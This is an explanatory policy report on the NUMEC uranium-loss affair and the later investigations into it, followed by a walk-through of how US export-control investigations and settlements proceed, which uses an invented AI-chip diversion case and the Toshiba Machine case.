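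Mixing made the loss even harder to trace. NUMEC fed scrap from many contracts through the same recovery line, one batch straight after another. On the rocket contract, it returned more uranium in total than it had received but about 67 kg less uranium-235, so some of what it returned must have been less enriched uranium from other jobs. In one 231 kg quantity of recovered scrap, the enrichment had fallen from 93.15% to 89.55%, a difference of about 8 kg of uranium-235. The General Accounting Office thought that either the loss had happened on the rocket contract, or losses from many jobs had built up unnoticed for years and ended up on that contract's account. The auditors thought the data suggested a loss spread over years, but weren't sure. Without knowing when or where in the plant the uranium was lost, nobody could work out who had been in a position to take it.

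### A debt paid in full

NUMEC and Westinghouse settled the account in November 1965, while the AEC's team was still at work. NUMEC agreed that it owed $1,134,849 for the uranium it had not returned on the rocket contract. Over the next year it returned material worth about $301,000 and paid about $834,000. Interest and charges for using the material raised its total cash cost to about $928,700. Its final shortage on the contract was about 67 kg.

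The General Accounting Office judged that the settlement reasonably protected the government's financial interest, and in accounting terms it did. But at about $12,000 per kilogram, 25 kg would have cost about $300,000, which a government that wanted a bomb would not have found expensive. Payment also removed the AEC's most practical reason to keep looking, since nobody owed it money any more. Shapiro had told the commissioners in August 1965 that NUMEC had paid up to $1 million for lost material in earlier years.

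### Why the totals differ

Published figures for the missing uranium range from about 93 kg to more than 330 kg. Most are compatible because they cover different periods and count different things.

| Uranium-235 | Period | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 93.8 kg | 1957 to October 1965 | Whole plant, after the AEC subtracted 84.2 kg of estimated known losses |
| About 94 kg | November 1965 | Uranium NUMEC still owed on the rocket contract alone, before later returns |
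| 178 kg | 1957 to October 1965 | Whole plant, all losses, explained or not |
| About 260 kg | 1957 to December 1966 | Whole plant, all losses in NUMEC's own records |
| 269 kg | 1957 to 1968 | Cumulative inventory difference in a later Energy Department history |
| 337 kg | 1957 to 1982 | Whole plant, after subtracting uranium found or measured during decommissioning |
| 345 kg | Life of the plant | The Energy Department's 269 kg plus 76 kg lost after 1968 |

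The first two figures are almost equal by coincidence. The 337 kg comes from the NRC's May 1982 letter to the FBI. The plant had a cumulative difference of 463 kg when it stopped processing highly enriched uranium in 1978. Babcock & Wilcox, its later owner, had recovered 95 kg while dismantling the plant and estimated that another 31 kg remained in the walls and floors.

Gilinsky and Mattson (2014), in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?*, put the unexplained loss at more than 330 kg by 1968, but the Energy Department's total for that date is 269 kg and did not pass 330 kg until after 1968. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*, Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, has also said that the unexplained losses in the few years after 1965 were even larger than those found in the 1965 inventory. However,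 the official total rose by 91 kg between October 1965 and the end of 1968, about as much as the 93.8 kg unexplained in 1965, and that increase may include losses with a known cause.

NUMEC had lost 178 kg of uranium by October 1965 and 260 kg by the end of 1966, each about 1.2% of everything the plant had received by then. It therefore kept losing uranium at roughly the same rate over those 14 months, while AEC officials visited repeatedly. A wasteful process explains this more easily than a single large theft in early 1965, though steady theft would also fit.

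### The investigation that did not start

On 14 February 1966 the AEC's staff told the commissioners that the accounting system assumed that licensees were honest. A shipper colluding with a foreign government could in theory send out more uranium than its records showed, and the system might never reveal it. The staff still advised the commissioners to tell Congress that the AEC had "no evidence or suspicion" of diversion, while admitting that it could not rule one out.

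The same day, Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, wrote to the congressional committee that oversaw the agency that an FBI inquiry was "not now warranted" without evidence or suspicion of a crime. Suspicion alone would have obliged the FBI to investigate. The AEC had just heard that its own methods were unlikely to detect a deliberate diversion, yet it treated the absence of evidence as a reason not to call in the FBI, which had other methods.

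Gilinsky and Mattson attribute this to the AEC's fear that publicity would expose its weak control over private firms and hurt its plans for nuclear power. They add that J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, did not want his agents working in a technical field they did not know. This is their interpretation of the motives, but the FBI's own 1976 summary supports part of it. According to the summary, the bureau had learned of the missing uranium and decided not to intervene "under the circumstances presented by AEC".

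The FBI did interview Shapiro in June 1966, after the AEC asked whether he should have registered as the agent of a foreign government. The question arose because NUMEC had set up a joint company, ISORAD, with Israel's atomic energy commission. The agents asked about his dealings with Israeli officials but not about the uranium.

Congress then asked its auditors to look at the plant's controls. In June 1967 the General Accounting Office reported that it had found no evidence of diversion and had no reason to question the AEC's view. But the auditors had been unable to follow the uranium through the plant because the records were incomplete. Their finding therefore rules out very little, since a competent theft would have been at least as hard to detect in those records as the uranium lost through a leaking filter.

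### The inquiry into Shapiro

The CIA revived the case. On 2 April 1968 its director, Richard Helms, asked Attorney General Ramsey Clark for a "discreet intelligence investigation" of Shapiro's relationship with the Israeli government. The CIA has blacked out the twelve lines in which Helms gave his reasons. Mattson presumes that they described environmental samples from Israel. Hoover approved the inquiry in May but noted that he doubted it was advisable.

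On 10 September four Israelis visited Apollo. NUMEC had asked the AEC to approve the visit and identified them as a scientific counsellor at the embassy, two men from a "Department of Electronics" and one from the Ministry of Defense. All four had ties to Israeli intelligence. The counsellor, Avraham Hermoni, ran the Washington station of LAKAM, a unit that collected scientific intelligence, and had been technical director of Israel's weapons development authority. Another of the visitors, Rafael Eitan, was a senior Mossad officer who had organised the capture of Adolf Eichmann and later ran the spy Jonathan Pollard.

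NUMEC told the AEC that the visitors had come to discuss small electric generators powered by plutonium. That may have been true, since Shapiro later wrote to Seaborg to ask how the AEC would license such generators. The visit shows that Israeli intelligence was interested in the plant and that at least some of the visitors hid their real jobs, but it does not explain how uranium disappeared before October 1965, three years before the visit.

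FBI agents tapped Shapiro's telephone without a warrant and recorded his plans for business in Israel. They also learned of a meeting at his home in November 1968 between Hermoni and a group of American scientists and technicians. Shapiro later told the AEC that the group had discussed how to help Israel with technical problems. Also that November, an informant gave the FBI a four-page description of how NUMEC packed its food irradiators. He said it would have been simple to hide large quantities of highly enriched uranium in them and ship it to Israel, but he did not claim to have seen anyone do so.

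In January 1969 the FBI's Pittsburgh office reported that the question of diversion "has not been resolved". The few people its agents had interviewed were suspicious of Shapiro but had offered nothing concrete. The bureau then turned to the easier question of whether Shapiro should keep his security clearance. Hoover sent the AEC a 56-page report in February and asked what it would do. AEC officials interviewed Shapiro in August and decided to take no action. In September Hoover told Helms that further inquiry was unlikely to produce stronger facts, and he closed the active investigation.

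In 1971 the clearance issue came up again, when Attorney General John Mitchell wanted to refuse Shapiro an upgraded clearance without a hearing. The AEC's commissioners avoided a decision by finding him a job at Westinghouse that needed no clearance. That ended the dispute between the agencies, and nobody reopened the question of the missing uranium for another five years.

### The reopening and the divided files

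In February 1976 the NRC, which was writing security rules for fuel plants, asked the CIA about rumours of theft at Apollo. Carl Duckett, the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, told a small group at the NRC, including Gilinsky, that the agency believed the missing uranium had ended up in Israel. The NRC's chairman informed the White House, and President Gerald Ford took an interest.

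Attorney General Edward Levi reviewed the FBI's files and wrote to Ford on 22 April. He said that because the FBI had not investigated the disappearance, his department could not state that there was no evidence to support a criminal charge. He listed ten offences that might apply, including concealment of a crime, which Mattson takes as a reference to federal officials. Levi then ordered the investigation. The General Accounting Office later found that the FBI did not focus on possible diversion until May 1976, nearly 11 years after the loss came to light, according to *GAO Investigates Israeli theft of weapons grade uranium from the US* by IRmep, a research group critical of pro-Israel lobbying in Washington.

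By then, several agencies with different purposes held the relevant information. Theodore Shackley, a senior CIA operations officer, told Senator John Glenn in 1977 that the CIA had wanted to clarify an intelligence estimate, while the FBI needed evidence for a criminal case. The CIA also had sources to protect. In April 1977 its general counsel, Anthony Lapham, questioned a decision not to discuss the agency's intelligence with the FBI or the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), one of the AEC's successors. ERDA had concluded that there was no evidence of diversion, which Lapham found "difficult to square with our intelligence information".

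Shackley briefed two FBI agents on 9 May, who told him that they had no hard evidence and that his material was not new to them. But according to his own briefing paper, the CIA had not given the bureau every detail it knew. Seven weeks later FBI agents interviewed Shapiro, who denied any diversion and said that he had never knowingly dealt with foreign intelligence officers. The agents did not challenge him, and Mattson infers that they had never heard of his contacts. The CIA's secrecy cannot fully explain this, because the FBI's Pittsburgh office had reported on Hermoni's intelligence network in 1969.

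The White House was also cautious, partly for diplomatic reasons. John Marcum, of the National Security Council staff, described the CIA's case in July 1977 as "persuasive, though not conclusive". On 2 August, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Jimmy Carter that there was no evidence to prove a diversion, leaving only instinct to judge by. With the secretary of state about to travel to the Middle East, Brzezinski wanted to keep attention on ERDA's technical arguments and "away from the CIA's information". He also wrote that the FBI had just finished its investigation, but it continued for two more years.

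Public statements were more confident than the private ones. Lee Gossick, the NRC's top staff official, told two House subcommittees that summer that there was no evidence anyone had stolen a significant amount of nuclear material. He had not attended the CIA's briefing. *Inquiry into Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978) records the dispute that followed. Gilinsky wrote to Congress that nobody could make such a categorical statement, and the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, conceded that "no conclusive evidence" was probably a better description of the Apollo case. That wording is compatible with a good deal of evidence of theft, whereas "no evidence" implies that investigators looked and found nothing.

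Congress asked the General Accounting Office to investigate, but the auditors could not get the files. The Attorney General refused access because the FBI's investigation was still open. The Director of Central Intelligence wrote in December 1977, after a newspaper article on the case, that the CIA could provide nothing more. The General Accounting Office (1979) told Representative John Dingell that it had no power to subpoena either agency or take them to court.

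The auditors could not publish their results. In June 1978 an FBI official had no objection to the draft on grounds of sensitivity, and in August a Justice Department official found no classified information in it. Then the CIA objected, and in October the FBI required the auditors to keep the entire report secret, although much of it came from the Energy Department. The government released a heavily redacted version in 2010 and a fuller one in 2014. The auditors could not say whether a diversion had occurred, but they thought that a timely joint effort by the Energy Department, the FBI and the CIA might have solved the case, "if they desired to do so".

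The FBI went on interviewing people until about 1980, and its file runs to 1982. The Justice Department brought no charges. Mattson speculates that it could not have used the warrantless wiretaps in court, that the CIA would not reveal its sources, or that foreign policy concerns prevented a prosecution. Insufficient evidence alone may explain the lack of charges. Shackley had told congressional staff that the CIA had no facts that "would stand up in court" to link NUMEC's uranium to Israel. The CIA had told the NRC that diversion was "a likely possibility", which might justify a warning to the president but falls well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

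### The case for ordinary losses

Shapiro, who died in 2016, consistently denied that he or anyone else had diverted uranium, and he thought the chance of anyone doing so successfully was minuscule. Representative Morris Udall questioned him in December 1978, though not under oath, and the transcript runs to 116 pages. His denials alone carry limited weight, because a guilty man would also have made them, but no investigator ever produced a document or recording in which he admitted a theft.

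Charles Keller, who led Oak Ridge's oversight of NUMEC's accounts and took part in the 1965 count, told the FBI in 1979 that sloppy handling, poor records and bad sampling had probably caused most of the loss. He added, however, that a thief would choose a badly run operation like this one. He believed that removing even 50 kg would have required a great deal of collusion, but NRC staff concluded that it would have been relatively easy.

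NUMEC was also doing unfamiliar work. It described one job with a large loss as "an extremely dirty and dusty process", and a Westinghouse official confirmed that nobody had enough experience with the process to judge the results. The AEC found that NUMEC lost more than comparable commercial plants, both in kilograms and as a share of throughput, but not by an unexpected amount. Gilinsky and Mattson see the same comparison as grounds for suspicion. The AEC had set no standard for an acceptable loss, so neither side has an agreed limit to judge NUMEC's losses against.

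The decommissioning provides the best physical evidence for innocent losses. Workers recovered 95 kg from the plant and estimated another 31 kg in its walls and floors. The total of 126 kg is more than the unexplained amount in 1965. But this uranium had built up over 21 years of operation, and nobody knows how much was there in 1965. Even after the recovery, 337 kg remained missing. Some of that had surely gone out in waste, as the AEC's 84.2 kg estimate implies, but nobody can now measure how much.

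### The case for diversion to Israel

Gilinsky and Mattson rest their case on a combination of facts. Israel wanted highly enriched uranium before it could make enough plutonium for weapons. NUMEC's security was lax, and it regularly sent sizeable nuclear shipments to Israel that the AEC did not check. Its owners and managers had close ties to Israel, and Shapiro knew senior Israeli intelligence and nuclear officials. These facts establish motive and opportunity, but not that anyone took uranium. Shapiro's support for Israel, which he never hid, was lawful.

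The most direct testimony came in March 1980, when a former employee told the FBI about an evening 15 years earlier, in late March or early April 1965. He said he had seen Shapiro pacing the loading dock while two men put tubes into steel cabinets on a truck. The tubes held canisters of a type the plant used for highly enriched uranium, and the shipping order gave Israel as the destination. He said an armed guard ordered him away, and the next day a manager threatened to fire him if he talked. His account matches the informant's theory about irradiators. But he did not claim to have seen inside the canisters, and he had an employment dispute with the plant's current owner. Mattson could not establish why the FBI dropped the lead.

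The dates are also a problem, because Oak Ridge had already found a gap of 88 kg on the rocket contract in September 1964, about six months before the night he described. That count was unreliable because the plant was running at the time, but if the shortage was real, a truck in the spring of 1965 could not have caused it. The truck would have had to be one of several shipments or carry uranium from other contracts.

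The strongest evidence, if accurate, comes from samples that the CIA reportedly took in 1968 near Dimona, Israel's nuclear complex. In June 1978 two Energy Department inspectors told Seaborg that someone had picked up enriched uranium in Israel identifiable as coming from the US enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Seaborg recorded the conversation the same day. The Washington Star reported in January 1979 that Alfred Starbird, a retired general at ERDA, had heard much the same from a CIA official. Both accounts are second-hand, and the CIA has not released its measurements or named the laboratory that made them.

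Seaborg's note also contains an innocent explanation, that the United States had lawfully supplied Israel with enriched uranium. Mattson replies that the lawful uranium was 93% enriched and was for a research reactor about 100 km from Dimona, whereas the CIA's sample was 97.7% enriched. Only Portsmouth made uranium of that grade, and all of it went into naval fuel, which NUMEC processed. If the 97.7% figure is right, the lawful supply cannot explain the sample. But the reporter Seymour Hersh wrote that Duckett and other investigators had acknowledged "no meaningful correlation" between the traces and NUMEC's uranium. Mattson disputes this. Edward Giller, another ERDA official at the CIA's briefing, warned that intelligence from human sources might be wrong.

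A confirmed reading of 97.7% would show that American naval uranium had reached Israel, which would be very strong evidence that somebody had diverted it. But to connect it to Apollo, an investigator would also have to rule out every other place that held such uranium. The rocket contract, on which the AEC recorded most of the shortage, used uranium enriched to about 93%, so the sample would not match the material that seemed to be missing. This mismatch does not rule out the plant as the source, because NUMEC thoroughly mixed material from different contracts.

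## How does an export-control investigation run from first tip to charge?

The regulator had the plant's books at NUMEC, but no agency keeps track of a controlled item once it leaves the United States. An export-control investigation therefore usually starts with an outside sign that the item is not where it should be.

The following example uses invented firms to illustrate the real procedure. A reseller in Texas sells 200 servers, each containing eight advanced AI chips, for $60 million to a data-centre company in South-East Asia. The reseller is allowed to ship to that country without a licence, and the export papers give the buyer's own data centre as the destination. The servers leave by air in March. The buyer has secretly agreed to pass them on to a customer in China and starts sending them there in batches. This requires a licence, which nobody has applied for. One sales manager at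 the reseller knows about the arrangement.

### Where the suspicion comes from

The first evidence BIS can see is the reseller's own paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the reseller or its freight forwarder must file the shipment's details in the government's Automated Export System before the servers leave, and that BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all search that system. The filing covers the journey only as far as the declared destination, and the only odd thing about it is that a young company is spending $60 million.

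Shipping records can point to a suspected diversion, but someone at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to notice it. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers controls on Russia and Belarus, found that specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand. Most of those interviewed did not know about or use the bureau's targeting guidelines. One looked at shipments 12 months old and another at shipments up to five years old, so the choice of suspects depended partly on who was searching.

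A US bank that handles payment for the servers may have to report the transaction to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime unit, if the money comes from an unrelated company in Hong Kong. In 2023 FinCEN and BIS asked banks to mark reports of possible export-control evasion with a common key term so that investigators could find them.

An employee or a competitor who lost the sale may also tip off the government. An insider can reveal what the seller knew, though some informants have grudges. The reseller might also report itself, since BIS treats firms that disclose their own violations more leniently. It would then normally have 180 days to submit its full account. The disclosure would give BIS documents that might otherwise take months to obtain, but the firm would have investigated itself first and have an interest in blaming one employee.

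Customs data from the buyer's country might show servers leaving for China soon after the shipment arrived. Such data seldom identify individual machines, so an analyst has to match the shipments by date, weight and value. A smuggler can defeat this by declaring the servers as something else.

Intelligence agencies may know more than any of these sources. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, officials who obtain relevant information must share it with the enforcement agencies, but only as far as they can while protecting their sources and methods. A BIS agent may therefore learn which company to investigate without receiving any evidence that can be used in court.

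### Arranging a visit

By October, a bank report and customs data have made a BIS specialist suspicious. The specialist proposes an end-use check, and a supervisor approves it. BIS can visit a buyer before approving a licence, but this sale did not need one, so the visit can only happen after shipment.

BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and works with the US embassy to set a date. An export control officer stationed in the region usually makes the visit, and agents travel from the United States to countries that no officer covers. As with a search, US officials need the host government's consent, which gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare and allows the host to prevent a check by not answering. In October 2022 BIS announced that it could put a company on its Unverified List if the host government had not allowed a check within 60 days, and could begin moving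 the company to the Entity List after another 60 days.

When the officer arrives in December, 40 servers have gone to China and 160 remain. Counting them may not prove diversion, because BIS's records show how many servers suppliers have shipped to the buyer in total, but not how many should be in one building on a given day. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. The buyer can claim that the other 40 are at a second site.

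A better method is to pick serial numbers from the export records and ask to see those machines. If the officer picks ten at random, there is about a 10% chance that all ten will be among the 160 still there. Picking machines from the racks wouldn't reveal any missing ones, because every machine in the racks is present.

A "favourable" rating means the officer could account for the items and saw no sign of misuse on the day of the visit. The buyer could send the remaining 160 servers to China the following week. The officer would also learn little about who was using the chips remotely over a network. The machines on display may also be fakes, as US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

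An "unfavourable" rating means there are signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong place. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused or had moved. An honest firm that has closed its office could also receive this rating.

Of the 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. It told the auditors that the share of unfavourable and unverified results, almost 20%, showed that the checks were effective. The checks did identify buyers who deserved suspicion, but about 70% of those results were unverified, meaning that nobody could complete the check. The 20% figure also cannot be used to estimate how common diversion is, because specialists had chosen shipments that looked risky.

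After an unfavourable or unverified check, the specialist must put the parties on an internal watch list. The specialist must also open an investigative lead if the check was unfavourable, and may nominate the parties for the public Unverified List if it was unverified. Suppliers must get a signed statement from a buyer on that public list before shipping even goods that need no licence. The auditors found no lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. Specialists had failed to put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on the watch list, and had taken more than a year to add another 23.

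The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found similar problems in China and Hong Kong. BIS had left open 99 of the 642 post-shipment checks it selected there in fiscal 2020 to 2024, and had never carried out 23 of them. Its managers learned of this from the auditors. The case system could not send reminders about overdue checks, so a supervisor had to open each record to look for progress. An investigation can therefore stall at this point without anyone deciding to stop it.

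### Obtaining records and holding cargo

In the invented case, the buyer cannot produce two of the ten servers. BIS rates the check unfavourable and opens a lead in January. Its agents now have several tools with different thresholds for use.

| Tool | What officials need | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Records demand or subpoena | A request relevant to a lawful inquiry | Weeks, or months if the firm resists |
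| Order to unload or return cargo | Reasonable grounds to believe a violation has occurred or will occur | Hours or days |
| "Is informed" letter | Usually an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use or user | Takes effect on receipt |
| Temporary denial order | An imminent violation | Takes effect without a hearing |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts | A vote within 30 days of a proposal's circulation |
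| Civil charging letter | Facts that BIS expects to prove as more likely true than not | Often years |
| Indictment | Probable cause | Months or years |

The agents begin in Texas, where a US court can compel cooperation. BIS can demand the reseller's records and subpoena documents or witnesses without a judge's approval. If the reseller refuses a subpoena, BIS has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish a violation of that order as contempt. Exporters generally have to keep their records for five years, so the emails and invoices from the sale should still exist. The foreign buyer can ignore a subpoena with less risk, although a refusal may contribute to a decision to add the buyer to the Entity List.

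Forcing a witness to testify is risky for the government. Under the U.S. Code, a witness cannot refuse to comply by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination, but if the witness claims it, the federal immunity statute bars prosecutors from using the compelled answers, or evidence derived from them, against that person. If BIS forced the sales manager to explain the deal, it could wreck the criminal case against the only person in Texas who knew about it.

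Meanwhile, the buyer has ordered another 300 servers, which are waiting at the airport in Dallas. BIS or customs officers can search and detain them, and BIS can order the airline to unload them. To keep them permanently, the government has to go through forfeiture, which the owner can contest in court. Detention is the surest way to prevent a diversion, but it works only while officers can still reach the goods, so it can't be used on the first 200 servers.

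### Stopping further sales

An "is informed" letter tells a firm that it needs a licence for a buyer, item or destination that did not previously require one. In August 2022, BIS used such a letter to require a licence for Nvidia's sales of its most advanced chips to China, several weeks before it published a general rule. In the invented case, a letter could stop the reseller from shipping to the buyer without a licence, but the buyer could still order from suppliers that had not received a letter. Because the letter is private, it is useful while agents are still watching the buyer.

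A temporary denial order reaches much further, because it warns every company in the United States and abroad to stop dealing with the named party in US goods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 766.24 Temporary denials* lets BIS's enforcement staff request the order from the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement without giving the target a chance to reply first. The staff must show that the order is necessary to prevent an "imminent" violation, which can mean one that is likely as well as one about to happen. Evidence that the earlier conduct was deliberate, covert or likely to recur helps show this, but a merely technical or careless breach does not. The 40 missing servers and the new order for 300 would probably be enough.

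The order can last up to 180 days, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can seek renewals of the same length, or of up to a year where there is a pattern of apparent violations. The target can contest a renewal and can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation. The Under Secretary then has five working days to decide. The order remains in force during the appeal. The rules do not limit the number of renewals, so an order can last indefinitely. BIS first denied the Iranian airline Mahan Airways export privileges for 180 days in March 2008, and was still renewing the order in 2024.

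Any agency on the committee can propose adding the buyer to the Entity List, and the members must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless they all agree to wait. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* lets an agency that loses the vote appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board and finally to the President. But the procedure sets no deadline for making a proposal, so a company can remain under suspicion for years without a vote. Listings do not expire, and the committee can remove a company only by a unanimous vote.

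Denial orders and Entity List entries stop lawful suppliers from dealing with the buyer. But because they are public, they also alert the buyer and its partners to the government's interest, and the remaining 160 servers may disappear that night.

### From suspicion to a charge

The agents find messages in which the sales manager discussed the customer in China. BIS can now charge the reseller in a civil case, and prosecutors can consider charging the manager.

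A civil case formally starts when BIS sends a charging letter, which sets out the alleged facts and violations. BIS often sends a draft first to give the firm a chance to settle. Once BIS issues the letter, the firm has 30 days to answer and can demand a hearing before an administrative law judge. Since 2022, BIS has published these letters when it files them.

In a criminal case, BIS's agents must persuade a federal prosecutor to take the case. The prosecutor can use a grand jury, a group of 16 to 23 citizens who meet in secret, to subpoena records and question witnesses. To search the manager's home or phone, agents need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause. The grand jury can indict only if at least 12 members agree. The court may keep the indictment sealed until the manager is in custody, or until a suspect abroad travels to a country that will extradite him.

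### Why prosecutors may ask BIS to wait

The government may run civil and criminal inquiries at once. In *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use information from a civil case, but noted that the government had not brought that case solely to obtain evidence for a prosecution. BIS can usually give prosecutors the records it has collected. Prosecutors can share much less in return, because under grand jury secrecy rules BIS generally needs a court order to use grand jury material in a civil case.

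Prosecutors often have good reasons to ask BIS to hold back. A firm that contests a charging letter can request documents and question witnesses, which would show the manager's lawyers much of the government's evidence before trial. A witness who speaks to both sets of investigators may give slightly different accounts, which the defence can exploit. A public order could also prompt the buyer's staff to destroy evidence or leave for a country that will not extradite them.

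BIS may reasonably want to act without waiting, since every month of delay gives the buyer time to order from another supplier. An executive order reprinted with the U.S. Code created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center. Its tasks include settling conflicts between criminal and administrative investigations that the agencies have not resolved themselves, and passing information between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies.

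### What happens when time runs out

The federal government usually has five years to bring criminal charges or start a civil penalty case. For civil penalties, the period starts when the violation occurs, not when the government discovers it, as the Supreme Court held in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a securities case. The inspector general's audit of export controls on Russia reports that BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close a case. BIS had closed only seven of the 290 cases on Russia or Belarus that it opened in the two years under review.

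In the invented case, BIS would have until March of the sixth year to charge the reseller over the original shipment. Suppose that in the summer of the second year, prosecutors ask BIS to wait while they seek bank records from abroad. In October of the fifth year, they conclude that the manager's messages are too ambiguous to prove that he acted willfully. BIS then has about five months to prepare a case that has been idle for more than three years. Some witnesses will have changed jobs, and the reseller's duty to keep its records may soon end.

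BIS can ask the reseller to sign a tolling agreement, which extends the deadline. A firm hoping for a lenient settlement often signs, but a hostile one has good reason to refuse. If prosecutors have formally asked another country for evidence, a court can suspend the criminal deadline for up to three years. In a conspiracy case, the five-year limit normally runs from the last act that furthered the scheme, so a later delivery can give prosecutors more time. A delay can therefore leave BIS unable to bring a civil case while criminal charges are still possible. The committee could still put the buyer on the Entity List, because listing restricts future trade and is not a penalty.

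### The maximum penalties

For each civil violation, BIS can impose a fixed maximum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* sets the fixed maximum at $374,474. Baker McKenzie explains that this 2025 figure remains in force because the government shutdown stopped publication of the October 2025 price data needed for a 2026 adjustment. Twice the value is greater for any transaction above about $187,000. For the invented sale, the maximum would be $120 million on a single charge, and BIS could bring further charges, such as for false statements. It could also revoke the reseller's licences and ban it from exporting.

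Under the U.S. Code, a criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for a large sale may be far higher than that fine, although a general federal law also allows criminal fines of twice the gain or loss from a crime. The convicted person must also forfeit the proceeds, and Commerce can bar them from exporting for up to ten years.

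### How many people do this work

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions in 2026, and 25 of its officials were stationed abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He was arguing for a larger budget, but the audits support his claim because they found overdue checks and missing follow-up.

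The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, up from the $235 million enacted for 2026 (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026). The enforcement unit would grow to 669 positions and the number of officials abroad to 65. The request includes 290 more agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who would decide which items need a licence and testify in criminal trials (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). Congress may well approve less, as it did for fiscal 2026, when the administration asked for $303 million (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025).

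BIS recorded 2,988 end-use checks worldwide in fiscal 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year. In fiscal 2024, it selected 174 shipments for checks in China and Hong Kong, which received almost 1.8 million US exports that year. BIS objects to such comparisons because most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and many others, such as farm goods, pose little risk. That objection is fair, but it does not show that 174 checks were enough.

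The auditors asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, saying that a fixed number would push officers to rush their visits. The auditors replied that BIS's annual performance plan already contains targets for end-use checks. GAO found that BIS also had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, even though its funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. Extra officers abroad should allow more checks, but only in countries whose governments let them in.

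## How are cases against suppliers settled, and do the penalties deter?

A supplier that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) catches breaking export rules is most likely to receive only a letter. In the year to September 2025, BIS sent 455 warning letters and reached 11 settlements, ten of which included a fine, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The settlements were among 53 completed administrative actions. Another 29 barred people from exporting after a criminal conviction, and 13 were temporary denial orders, mostly against Russian airlines.

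### What a firm admits, and what stays secret

In a warning letter, BIS tells the recipient that it believes a violation took place and closes the matter without a charge. The recipient does not admit wrongdoing or pay a penalty. BIS does not normally publish these letters, so the firm's customers and competitors rarely find out. BIS can, however, count the letter against the firm in a later case.

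In a civil settlement, BIS shows the firm a draft of the charges, and the two sides agree on a penalty. Firms could once settle without admitting or denying anything. In June 2022 BIS announced that it would end this practice and require firms to admit the underlying facts, as ICAT Logistics' *BIS Enforecement Running High* recounts. But the firm admits only the conduct in the published charges, and no witness has to testify. The public seldom learns who tipped off the investigators, which managers approved the sales, which other shipments BIS looked at and dropped, or where the goods are now.

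BIS can suspend part of a fine, and the firm never has to pay that part if it keeps to the agreement. Integra Technologies sold about $6.7 million of transistors and related products that reached Russian users through two distributors. BIS fined the company $3.3 million and suspended $1.5 million of it. BIS can also deny a firm export privileges for years, but it often suspends the denial too. M&M Wireless and three people settled 94 alleged violations, including false statements that undervalued exports, without paying a fine. They accepted compliance training and a suspended three-year denial.

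Some agreements require the firm to pay an outside monitor, who checks its compliance and reports to the government. These reports usually stay confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the firm has improved.

Prosecutors can also offer a deferred prosecution agreement or negotiate a guilty plea. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they file a charge and drop it after a set period if the firm meets the terms. The firm accepts a statement of facts but is not convicted. A firm that pleads guilty admits the crime in court and is convicted, so it may lose licences and government contracts. Even a plea covers only the conduct both sides agreed to include.

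### Six cases

Toshiba Machine's court fine was tiny compared with the value of the sale. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape submarine propellers. The four largest were worth about $17 million. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine had told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, wrote to CoCom, the Paris committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls. The ministry questioned Toshiba Machine, accepted its denial, and acted only in 1987, after the United States had supplied further evidence.

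By then it was too late to prosecute the sale of the four large machines, so Japanese prosecutors charged later exports of parts and software. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The political reaction did far more damage. The chairman and president of the parent company, Toshiba, resigned. The US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and, with some exceptions, barred both parent companies from federal contracts. But Congress created these sanctions after the sale, so neither firm could have weighed them when it decided to sell.

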